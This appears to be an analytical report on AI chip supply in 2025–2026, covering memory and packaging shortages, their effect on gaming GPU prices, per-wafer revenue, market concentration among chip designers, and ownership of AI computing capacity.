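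*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the newest estimate (October 2026), found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Growth was faster in 2023, which Epoch AI attributes to demand for AI chips, mainly H100s, after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the data suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026.

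Two later reports fit the idea of a lull. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom, Google's design partner, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That is twice the capacity it shipped in the previous quarter, and slightly more than all the designers together sold in the last quarter of 2024. Nvidia's October results were the first to include Vera Rubin racks, but the company gave neither the number shipped nor an average price (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

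Rubin could raise capacity sharply even if Nvidia made no more chips than before. Nvidia shipped about a million AI chips in the third quarter of 2025. The same number of Rubin GPUs would add 8.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what the whole industry sold that quarter.

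## Shared factories and memory, and the effect on gaming cards

Nvidia's gaming and data-centre chips have different circuits, memory and prices, but they depend on the same few factories. AI companies want more than those factories can make, and in 2026 gaming cards became scarcer and more expensive. Nvidia has confirmed part of this, and the rest comes from leaks and press reports.

### The suppliers both kinds of chip need

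A factory prints circuits by coating a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shining ultraviolet light through a patterned mask and etching away the areas that the pattern leaves exposed. It repeats this layer after layer, as IAPS describes. The finest layers of the newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines for it. TSMC uses these machines to make processors, and the memory makers use them for their newest DRAM, the type of memory in HBM, GDDR and ordinary PC memory.

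| Input | Needed for | Suppliers and shares |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | both kinds of chip, newest memory | ASML, 100% |
| Wafers at 3 and 5 nanometres | both kinds of chip | TSMC, the vast majority |
| CoWoS packaging | data-centre GPUs, most custom chips | TSMC, nearly all |
| HBM | data-centre GPUs, most custom chips | SK Hynix 62%, Micron 21%, Samsung 17% (mid-2025) |
| GDDR7 | gaming and workstation cards | the same three companies |

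The TSMC entries come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. The HBM shares are estimates for the second quarter of 2025 from Counterpoint, a market research firm. Nvidia's newest chips have since moved to HBM4, which may have changed the ranking of HBM suppliers. Among large AI chip designers, only Huawei relies on a separate manufacturing chain.

Gaming cards use neither HBM nor CoWoS packaging. If Nvidia makes fewer of them, it frees wafers at TSMC, but those wafers help AI buyers only if Nvidia can also get more HBM and packaging capacity.

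### Memory is probably the scarcest input

Advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023. Epoch AI judged HBM to be perhaps the scarcest of the three in late 2025. That December, a Micron executive called the shortfall "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry.

Epoch AI's component data loosely fit that judgement. Epoch estimated how much of the world's HBM and CoWoS supply Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used, running 10,000 simulations to allow for errors. For 2025, the four companies' estimated use exceeded the entire supply of HBM in about 5% of the simulations, and almost never exceeded the supply of CoWoS. Their use of HBM was therefore probably closer to the limit, or the HBM estimate was less certain. Other companies may have bought the rest. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of HBM went to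 other buyers, while Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling it ahead of US export controls.

By August 2026 the shortage had spread well beyond memory. Jensen Huang told analysts that "everybody is really running flat out", according to Fortune (2026). He forecast that Nvidia's revenue would grow 70% the following year, and said there was enough demand for faster growth but not enough supply.

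Nvidia's latest forecast suggests that its parts are also getting more expensive. Its gross margin was 74.8% in the October quarter, and it expects 71 to 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to the company statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). At those margins, Nvidia would spend $28 to $29 on every $100 of sales, up from about $25. Memory prices are a likely cause because HBM is the largest component cost. The switch to Vera Rubin racks may also contribute, since Blackwood notes that they combine many parts with different costs.

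### Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia has responded by promising to buy parts years ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the 8-K form Nvidia filed with US regulators on 17 November. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the same figure and a total of $540 billion that includes commitments to customers.

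*엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a report from the Korean news agency Yonhap, attributes the August total of $279 billion mainly to long-term memory contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* puts the memory contracts at $160 billion, which would be about 57% of that total. It is three times what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent on all their chip components in 2025.

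The products Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so $390 billion would cover more than three years at that rate. Nvidia expects to grow, which would shorten that period. The contracts give suppliers a reason to build factories, because they already have a buyer. But the contracts also leave less memory for companies that order later, and Nvidia could end up with parts it doesn't need if demand for AI falls.

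Most of the new capacity will not help gamers soon. On 17 November Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer of substrates, which gaming GPUs also need, will expand its production for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is also expanding its substrate output for Nvidia, and the packaging companies Amkor and SPIL are adding advanced packaging lines, which should reduce dependence on TSMC.

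TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Micron said in December 2025 that its new memory factory in Idaho would produce its first wafers in mid-2027. A new factory usually takes many more months to reach full output, so memory could remain in short supply into 2028 if AI demand keeps growing.

### How HBM takes capacity from other memory

Memory makers can use much of the same equipment for HBM and ordinary DRAM, but HBM needs far more wafers per gigabyte. Micron estimates that it takes about three times as many as DDR5, the standard memory in PCs, and expects that ratio to rise in later generations.

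HBM dies are less dense because they need room for the vertical copper columns and for a much wider connection. Manufacturers also lose memory when stacking fails, since one bad die can waste the 11 good ones in a 12-die stack. If each die has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, only 89% of stacks work (0.99^12 ≈ 0.886). At 98%, 78% work.

Suppose a company has 100 wafers, each of which could produce 100 units of ordinary memory. If it moves 20 wafers to HBM, it makes 8,000 units of ordinary memory and about 670 units of HBM. Its output of ordinary memory falls by 20%, and the world's total supply of memory shrinks even though the factory processes as many wafers as before.

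The 20.7 TB of HBM4 in a Vera Rubin rack takes up as much wafer capacity as about 62 TB of ordinary DRAM, because HBM4 needs about three times as much capacity per bit. The rack's CPUs need at least another 28 TB of DRAM. The total, about 90 TB, is roughly the memory in 2,800 RTX 5090s. The same wafer capacity would probably supply fewer cards than that, because GDDR7 also stores fewer bits per wafer than DDR5.

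The trade ratio also links the prices of HBM and ordinary memory. Bernstein forecast a price of $53 a gigabyte for HBM4. Ordinary memory would bring in the same revenue per wafer at about $18 a gigabyte, a third of that price. PC memory cost a few dollars a gigabyte in early 2025, so its price could rise several times over before memory makers had a reason to switch production back from HBM. HBM costs more to stack and test, so switching would become worthwhile somewhat below $18, but long-term contracts may delay it even after prices reach that level.

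This affects gaming cards through GDDR7. In July, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo* that a 3 GB GDDR7 chip cost two to three times as much as a 2 GB one. Replacing the RTX 5080's eight 2 GB chips with 3 GB ones would raise its memory by 50%, from 16 GB to 24 GB, but its maker would pay 100 to 200% more for that memory.

### What one wafer earns

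Nvidia doesn't publish its revenue per wafer, so the figures here are estimates. The number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer is approximately:

```
dies = π × (d/2)² / A  −  π × d / √(2 × A)
```

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the area of one die. The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For the RTX 5090's 750 mm² die, this gives 94 − 24 = 70 dies. A data-centre Blackwell GPU has two dies of about 800 mm² each. A wafer holds about 64 of these dies, enough for 32 GPUs.

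| Estimate, before defects | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Products per wafer | 70 | 32 |
| Price of each | $1,999 (launch price) | $37,500 (middle of Epoch AI's range) |
| Revenue per wafer | $140,000 | $1.2 million |

A wafer of B200s therefore brings in about nine times as much, though Nvidia has to pay for HBM and packaging out of that. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs $6,400 to make, which leaves $31,100 per chip, or about $1 million per wafer. The gaming figure is too high, because card makers and shops keep part of the $1,999. Even if Nvidia received all of it and paid nothing for the card's memory, cooler or board, the B200 wafer would still earn seven times as much. If defects also ruined a third of the B200s and none of the gaming chips, the B200 wafer would earn nearly five times as much.

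The comparison is much closer for a company that is short of memory rather than wafers. The next table uses launch prices for the cards and counts each gigabyte of HBM as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM.

| Product | Price | Price per mm² of die | Price per GB of DRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | $429 | $2.40 | $27 |
| Radeon RX 9070 XT, 16 GB | $599 | $1.70 | $37 |
| GeForce RTX 5080, 16 GB | $999 | $2.60 | $62 |
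| GeForce RTX 5090, 32 GB | $1,999 | $2.70 | $62 |
| RTX PRO 6000, 96 GB | about $8,500 | $11.30 | $89 |
| B200, 180 GB of HBM | about $37,500 | $23 | $69 |

The B200 earns nearly nine times as much as the RTX 5090 per unit of silicon area, but only about 11% more per gigabyte of DRAM. The true gap for memory is wider, because Nvidia receives less than the shop price of a gaming card. Even so, a wafer shortage gives Nvidia a much stronger reason to make fewer gaming cards than a memory shortage does.

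The two shortages should also affect different cards. If memory were the only problem, Nvidia would do best to cut cheap cards with a lot of memory, such as the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti, and keep the RTX 5090. But the RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 die as the RTX 5090 and earns more per gigabyte of memory and per die, so Nvidia has a reason to put those dies in workstation cards in either shortage.

### What happened to gaming cards in 2026

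Only one of the main reports about GeForce cards this year comes from Nvidia.

| Month | Report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January | Nvidia cut the supply of GPUs to card makers by 15–20% | leak |
| May | High memory and system prices slowed consumer PC demand | official |
| July | RTX 50 Super cards were ready, but GDDR7 prices held them back | unconfirmed report |
| September | RTX 60 cards might not arrive until 2028 | leak |
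| October | Nvidia ended production of the RTX 5090 | leak |
| November | Nvidia will cut supply by a further 20–30% until January | leak |

In the official statement with its results for the quarter to April, Nvidia said that strong workstation sales made up for consumer demand "tempered by elevated memory and systems prices", according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Moves Gaming Segment Under “Edge Computing”, Posts 29% Revenue Growth*. Nvidia described weaker consumer demand there but did not mention supplying fewer GPUs.

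TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* covers the January and November cuts. The November claim started on Board Channels, a Chinese forum for hardware distributors, and concerns only China. According to the claim, Nvidia has already told card makers to expect 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November 2026 to January 2027. If this cut came on top of the January one, supply would be 32 to 44% below its level before January. TechPowerUp notes that Nvidia has extended such policies to other regions before.

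The evidence that Nvidia is ending RTX 5090 production is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* traces the claim to a notice from an unnamed factory, which one leaker posted and another confirmed, and calls it unverified. According to the notice, Nvidia will stop making all versions of the card, including those for China. The second leaker added that GB202 dies will go only into professional and data-centre cards. The top GeForce card would then be a 24 GB RTX 5080, and the 16 GB version would disappear. The 24 GB card would need the 3 GB memory chips whose price was reportedly delaying the RTX 50 Super in July, so either Nvidia has accepted the higher cost or at least one of the two reports is wrong.

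Reports of a delay to Nvidia's RTX 60 series differ on its length. Ahmed (2026) relays a leaker's claim in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*. TechPowerUp cites a report in Taiwan's *Commercial Times* that Nvidia had aimed to start mass production by the end of 2027 and may now miss that date. The RTX 50 series arrived in January 2025, a little over two years after the RTX 40 series, so a 2028 launch would make the next gap at least three years.

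Prices are the best-documented effect because anyone can check them. The RTX 5090 now sells for about twice its launch price. TechPowerUp lists several price increases for Blackwell gaming cards over the autumn, including one of up to $500, and reports that GPU makers were steering distributors towards the RTX 30 series, which dates from 2020.

### Diverted wafers, memory prices or weak demand

The revenue figures make it plausible that Nvidia is moving wafers from gaming to AI. Its fiscal 2026 gaming revenue equals the launch price of about 8 million RTX 5090s, which would need about 114,000 wafers. At the 2025 pace, data-centre GPU shipments are about 4 million a year, which would need about 125,000 wafers if each GPU has two dies. Gaming may therefore use about as many wafers as AI while earning a twelfth of the revenue.

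On those assumptions, cutting gaming output by a quarter for three months would free about 7,000 wafers, enough for roughly 230,000 data-centre GPUs. At Epoch AI's prices for the B300, Nvidia would gain around $10 billion in data-centre sales and lose about $1 billion in gaming sales. The *Commercial Times* reports that new orders for B300s take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so Nvidia would have no trouble selling the extra GPUs.

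But the 230,000 GPUs would also need about 1.8 million stacks of HBM and room on the CoWoS lines. If HBM is still the input in shortest supply, the extra wafers would go unused until more memory was available. TSMC can switch wafers between the RTX 50 series and Blackwell because it makes both on the same family of processes. Rubin's main dies use the newer 3-nanometre process, though, so cutting GeForce production doesn't free up capacity for them. As buyers move from Blackwell to Rubin, Nvidia should need fewer of the wafers that gaming cards use, which makes a long-lasting diversion of wafers from gaming cards less likely.

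GB202 is the exception because Nvidia can put the same die in an RTX PRO 6000 and sell it for about four times as much, without needing HBM or CoWoS. Workstation sales were already growing quickly, and the *Commercial Times* reports that RTX PRO cards now take longer to deliver than the B300. If Nvidia has stopped making the RTX 5090, the most likely reason is that it can sell the die for more in workstation cards.

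Memory prices better explain other effects on gaming cards. The RTX 50 Super was reportedly finished, so the cost of GDDR7 accounts for its delay more directly than a shortage of wafers would. Nvidia also cited memory in its May statement. High prices also reduce graphics card sales because anyone building a PC has to buy ordinary memory and a solid-state drive too, and may put off the whole purchase.

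However, memory costs cannot explain the price of the RTX 5090. The increase from $1,999 to $4,000 works out to about $63 for each of the card's 32 gigabytes, so GDDR7 would have to cost more per gigabyte than Bernstein's forecast for HBM4, the memory on Rubin GPUs. Buyers are paying for scarcity, and some probably want the card for AI, since it has more memory than any other GeForce card.

Card prices rose while distributors ran short of stock, which means supply fell by more than demand did. Weak demand alone would have left shops with unsold cards, which they would have discounted. Nvidia can still be right that consumers bought less, but that would be a result of the shortage rather than its cause, because people buy fewer cards when a card and the PC around it cost more.

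Expensive memory seems to have held back the cheaper cards and the Super models, while the RTX 5090's dies seem to have gone to customers who pay more. An official statement supports the first explanation. The second rests on leaks, long delivery times and a strong financial incentive, and it would be much weaker if shops had plenty of RTX 5090s again.

### AMD cards and consoles

AMD's Radeon cards are a useful test of these explanations because AMD has less reason to take wafers away from them. Its RX 9000 cards use TSMC's 4-nanometre process, while the main dies of its newest Instinct accelerator use the 2-nanometre process. Radeon cards still need memory, though, and AMD has less room in its prices to absorb the cost. If memory became $5 a gigabyte more expensive, 16 GB would cost another $80, which is 13% of the RX 9070 XT's launch price but only 8% of the RTX 5080's.

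AMD could gain customers if Nvidia really is cutting supply, but it would have to buy more memory from the same three companies to serve them. It may also have no new generation to offer soon, as TechPowerUp has relayed a rumour that neither AMD nor Nvidia will release new gaming cards before 2028, later than most card makers expected in June. AMD still publishes its gaming revenue separately, as Mujtaba points out, so its accounts will give a clearer picture of the gaming market than Nvidia's.

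Consoles show the effect of memory prices most clearly. The standard PlayStation 5 uses an AMD chip made on an older TSMC process that Nvidia's AI GPUs don't need, so it competes with AI mainly for memory. Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips pushed up memory prices for consoles, phones and cars in 2025. The PlayStation 5's 16 GB of memory costs $48 at $3 a gigabyte. At $18 a gigabyte, the price at which ordinary memory would earn as much per wafer as HBM4, it would cost $288, more than half of the console's original price of $499.

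When memory is expensive, a graphics card company can sell a version with less of it, but Sony and Microsoft can't do this with their consoles because developers write games for the full 16 GB. They have to raise the price, accept a smaller profit or wait for memory to become cheaper.

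## Who designs AI chips and who owns them

Nvidia designs the chips that provide most of the world's AI computing capacity, but Google owns more of that capacity than any other company. Nvidia sells its chips, while Google kept almost all of its own until 2026, when it began delivering them to other companies' data centres. Whether these deliveries weaken Nvidia's position depends partly on whether it is measured in chips, capacity or money.

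### Designers' shares by chips, capacity and money

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designed about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and that Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of the computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. Google came second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the capacity of Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents (range 3.1 to 4.5 million), about a fifth of the world total.

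Nvidia's share of computing capacity is larger than its share of chips because many of its rivals' chips were less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2024, Google received about 559,000 TPUs, equivalent in capacity to 183,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia shipped about 1.07 million AI chips, equivalent to 832,000 H100s. Most of the TPUs were the small fifth-generation v5e, which counts as a fifth of an H100.

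Nvidia's share is even larger when measured in money. Its data-centre revenue was $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, which roughly matches calendar 2025, and computing usually makes up 80 to 85% of that, or about $160 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs in 2025. AMD sold about $6 billion of AI chips if its fourth quarter matched the first three. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips cost about $5.6 billion at $4,000 each. On these figures, Nvidia accounted for about 87% of the money and Google's TPUs for about 7%. These shares exclude Huawei, which sells almost entirely in China.

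The 87% partly reflects Nvidia's high prices. Google pays its design partner far less for a TPU than Nvidia charges for a comparable GPU, so switching from GPUs to TPUs reduces total spending as well as Nvidia's share of it.

Nvidia's share is lowest in a forecast for 2027. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts that custom chips will outsell GPUs for the first time, at 15.3 million of 26.0 million units. Nvidia would ship 9.1 million chips, 18% more than in 2026, but its share of units would fall from about 49% to 35.1%. Google would ship 8.0 million, more than twice as many as in 2026, and its share would rise from about 22% to 30.9%. The 2026 shares are calculated from the forecast's growth rates.

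These estimates can change a lot. Epoch AI last updated its sales data on 24 November 2026, and its changelog describes two large revisions earlier in the year. In January it raised its estimate of the TPUs' capacity by 36% after concluding that Google had moved to newer generations sooner than it had assumed. Without that change, Google's share of capacity would be about 16% instead of 20%. In March it cut its estimate of Trainium2 shipments from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, which removed roughly 0.7 million H100-equivalents. Errors of this size would not eliminate Nvidia's large lead in capacity, but they might change the ranking of the smaller designers.

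### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition regulators use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares:

```
index = (share of seller 1)² + (share of seller 2)² + ...
```

A market with one seller scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 10 × 10² = 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives large sellers more weight. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

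If Nvidia has 65% of AI computing capacity and Google has 18%, both slightly below Epoch AI's estimates, their squared shares add 4,225 + 324 = 4,549 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration. The other designers share the remaining 17%, which would add at most 289, if one company held all of it. The index therefore lies between 4,549 and 4,838.

| What the shares measure | Largest shares | Index |
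|---|---|---|
| AI capacity by designer, late 2025 | Nvidia 65%, Google 18% | 4,549 to 4,838 |
| Spending on AI chips, 2025 | Nvidia 87%, Google 7% | about 7,600 |
| AI chips shipped, 2026 | Nvidia 49%, Google 22% | at least 2,850 |
| AI chips shipped, 2027 forecast | Nvidia 35%, Google 31% | at least 2,190 |
| Desktop graphics cards, third quarter of 2025 | Nvidia 92%, AMD 7% | about 8,500 |

Every measure is above 1,800, including the forecast in which Nvidia has barely a third of the units.

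The market for gaming cards is more concentrated than the market for AI chips by any of these measures. Jon Peddie Research put Intel's share of desktop graphics cards at 1% in late 2025, so AMD was the only sizeable alternative to Nvidia. The count leaves out consoles, most of which use AMD chips. Gamers can't design their own chips as Google did, and no gamer buys enough cards to bargain over the price.

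The index also depends on which chips are counted as part of the market. In 2025 companies could not buy TPUs or Trainium chips to install in their own buildings. If only Nvidia and AMD count as sellers, Nvidia had about 96% of sales that year and the index was about 9,300, higher than for gaming cards. Google's decision to sell TPUs to other companies therefore matters more to buyers than growth in the number it makes for itself.

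### TPUs for sale

Broadcom, the main design partner for TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, as Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. The total computing capacity of these shipments doubled because the average chip also became more powerful, going from about 2.1 H100-equivalents to 2.5, the same as a B200.

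That quarter ran from May to early August, so it is roughly comparable to Nvidia's quarter to July, when Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $89 billion. If four-fifths of that came from computing, and Nvidia earned $38,000 to $49,000 per GPU (Epoch AI's range for the B300), it sold 1.5 to 1.9 million GPUs, or 3.6 to 4.7 million H100-equivalents. TPUs would then make up 30 to 36% of the two companies' combined new capacity. TPUs made up about 23% of the combined stock at the end of 2025, so Google seems to have been gaining on Nvidia by mid-2026.

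Google has also begun selling TPUs to other companies. Anthropic was the first very large customer. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic committed in 2025 to more than a million TPUs, of which it would buy about 400,000 and rent about 600,000 through Google's cloud. *Anthropic’s Gigawatt-Scale TPU Deal with Broadcom Creates a Structural Advantage* (Burke, 2026) describes a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027.

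*AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them. The TPUs would add to OpenAI's own chip and the systems it uses or has contracted for from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.

Google's TPU contracts are much larger than its TPU sales so far. Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker* quotes Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, as saying that deliveries to customers' data centres began in the second quarter of 2026 and that the "vast majority" of the revenue will come in 2027. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, Google called TPU systems "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of its cloud revenue, which rose 103% to $30.7 billion.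 Google did not say how much of the increase came from TPUs. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* relays a claim by Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, that its chip business is twice the size of a cloud rival's. Kurian was speaking to investors, so the claim needs better support.

Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing shows how much the company must grow to fulfil these contracts. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's TPU and GPU contracts at $800 billion, and Parekh ties about $400 billion of that to TPUs. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in total in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would take about 45 years to spend $800 billion, so Google and Nvidia will receive the full amount only if Anthropic grows enormously.

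### Nvidia's sales to companies with their own chips

Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers that design their own chips haven't slowed, as they should have by now if custom chips were replacing Nvidia's. For the quarter to October 2026, secwatch.observer lists $60.1 billion of Nvidia data-centre revenue from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from everyone else. Revenue from everyone else was 195% higher than a year earlier. Since total data-centre revenue grew 110%, revenue from hyperscalers must have risen about 71%, from $35 billion.

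Google is also a large Nvidia customer. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue, or roughly $17 billion, to Google, so Google spent more on Nvidia's products that year than on TPUs. One reason is that Google rents GPUs to cloud customers whose software runs on CUDA. An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI also says that a TPU shortage forced Google to buy many GPUs. If so, the two kinds of chip are not competing for Google's orders, because Google takes all it can get of both.

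| Company | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2025 | Capital spending, 2025 | Own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | about $110 billion | small numbers |
| Meta | about 13% | $72 billion | small numbers |
| Google | about 9% | about $90 billion | millions |
| Oracle | 7–8% | about $35 billion | none |

Google buys about half as much from Nvidia per dollar of capital spending as Microsoft or Meta does. This suggests that a company with a successful custom chip buys less from Nvidia than it otherwise would, even as its purchases continue to rise. Nvidia's revenue alone cannot show these lost sales while demand exceeds supply.

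The 2027 forecast is less threatening to Nvidia when converted to capacity. A Rubin chip equals about 8.8 H100s, and an eighth-generation TPU probably equals about three, if its 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed. At DIGITIMES's volumes, Google's 8.0 million chips would provide about 24 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 9.1 million would provide about 80 million if all were Rubins, or about 51 million if half were Blackwells. Nvidia would have two to three times Google's capacity while shipping only 14% more chips. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* puts Google's own projection at 10 million TPUs in 2027, which would narrow the gap only slightly.

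Nvidia's growth may be slowing. It expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027, up 12% from $115.8 billion the quarter before, when revenue grew 20%. Because the new quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, revenue per week would rise only about 4%. However, Nvidia has often beaten its own forecasts, and the supply of parts, rather than demand, could be limiting its growth. The October results were the first since Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, is running the company in the meantime.

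### Who owns the chips

Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated, although their design may be spreading out. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI computing capacity in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the total. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

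Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a chip as owned by the company that controls it, even if investors share the legal title or the chip is collateral for a loan. A chip that a cloud company rents out counts as the cloud company's.

Google owes its lead to TPUs, which make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. If every TPU were removed from the world's stock, Google would hold about 6% of the rest. That overstates the effect of TPUs, because Google would have bought more GPUs without them, but it could not have bought 4 million H100-equivalents at Nvidia's prices for what it paid Broadcom.

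By the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, ownership is still much less concentrated than design. With Google at 25% and the other four sharing 46% equally, the five would contribute about 1,150. But the index treats the owners as separate competitors, and several of them also supply the companies they compete with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025:

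| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

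OpenAI and Anthropic were using about 15% of the world's capacity and owned almost none of it. Anthropic depends on Google for many of its chips, even though its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini. Google DeepMind was using about a third of Google's capacity, and the rest went to cloud customers, advertising, search and other products. Google can therefore decide how to divide its hardware between its own models and its competitors.

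Anthropic's plan to buy 400,000 TPUs outright should make it less dependent on Google's cloud, although Google would still design the chips. SpaceX, by contrast, now rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

### What smaller buyers can get

Large buyers are spending so much that it is hard for anyone else to compete for supply. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of $735 billion to $750 billion for 2026, up from just over $640 billion in their January plans. They had spent about $305 billion by the end of June, so they would have to spend at least $430 billion in the second half to meet those plans. Some of this capital spending pays for buildings and, at Amazon, warehouses.

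Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers also pay Nvidia less per chip than the average customer. The analyst Carmi Levy, quoted by longform.social, argues that a few owners this large can influence prices, terms and availability for everyone who has to rent from them.

Nvidia's sales figures partly contradict the idea that big buyers are squeezing out everyone else. Revenue from customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled over the year to October 2026, and their share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. But that share was down from about half in the April quarter, as hyperscalers' purchases had grown about twice as fast since then. The non-hyperscaler category also includes AI clouds such as CoreWeave, which rent much of their capacity to companies as large as OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Universities and hospitals that want a few dozen GPUs account for very little of this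 revenue.

Custom chips give small companies less choice than GPUs do. A small company can order a server of Nvidia or AMD GPUs from Dell, put it in its own building and sell it later. It can't buy Trainium chips, only rent them from Amazon, and so far the buyers of TPU systems have been very large companies. A small company that moves its software to TPUs pays less if Google passes on the saving, but it then depends on one chip designer and has very few companies to rent from. Oracle's decision to offer TPUs helps somewhat, because customers can now compare two clouds. Google's supply is also tight enough that Ashkenazi planned to use other companies' data-centre capacity until Google can build more.

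For small buyers, the main benefit of custom chips so far is probably indirect. Each TPU Google installs for its own work is one fewer GPU it has to order, and the threat of losing large customers may keep Nvidia's prices down. There is little sign of that yet in Nvidia's gross margin, which is about 75%.

### Broadcom, Marvell and the other custom chips

Most companies that design their own AI chips rely on a design partner. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the TPU's overall architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design (working out where every circuit goes) and manages the supply. Only a few companies have the engineers and circuit designs for this work, particularly for the fast links between chips.

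Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) forecasts that Broadcom will have 60% of the custom AI chip business in 2027 and Marvell, which has worked on Amazon's Trainium, 8%. Marvell's shipments would double, but its share would fall because the market would grow faster. Broadcom and Marvell's shares alone would give the business a Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, of at least 3,664. That is about twice the level above which US regulators consider a market highly concentrated. Hashrate Index, an industry blog, puts Broadcom's current share at about 70% and lists Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Apple as its customers. A company that leaves Nvidia for a custom chip therefore often moves from one dominant supplier to another.

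Broadcom keeps roughly $7,000 on each seventh-generation TPU after production costs, which would come to about $5.6 billion in a quarter on 800,000 chips. Google still saves a great deal compared with buying GPUs, so the two companies split what would have been Nvidia's profit.

Google is trying to rely less on Broadcom for its TPUs. Broadcom works on the seventh-generation TPU and the new training chip, the TPU 8t, under an agreement that runs to 2031. But Google chose the Taiwanese company MediaTek for its inference chip, the TPU 8i, and The Next Web reports that Google is also talking to Marvell about two more chips. As MediaTek's chip reaches volume production, Broadcom's shipments will become a less complete count of TPUs. A company that orders a few hundred thousand chips could hardly afford three design partners, because each separate design adds to the fixed cost.

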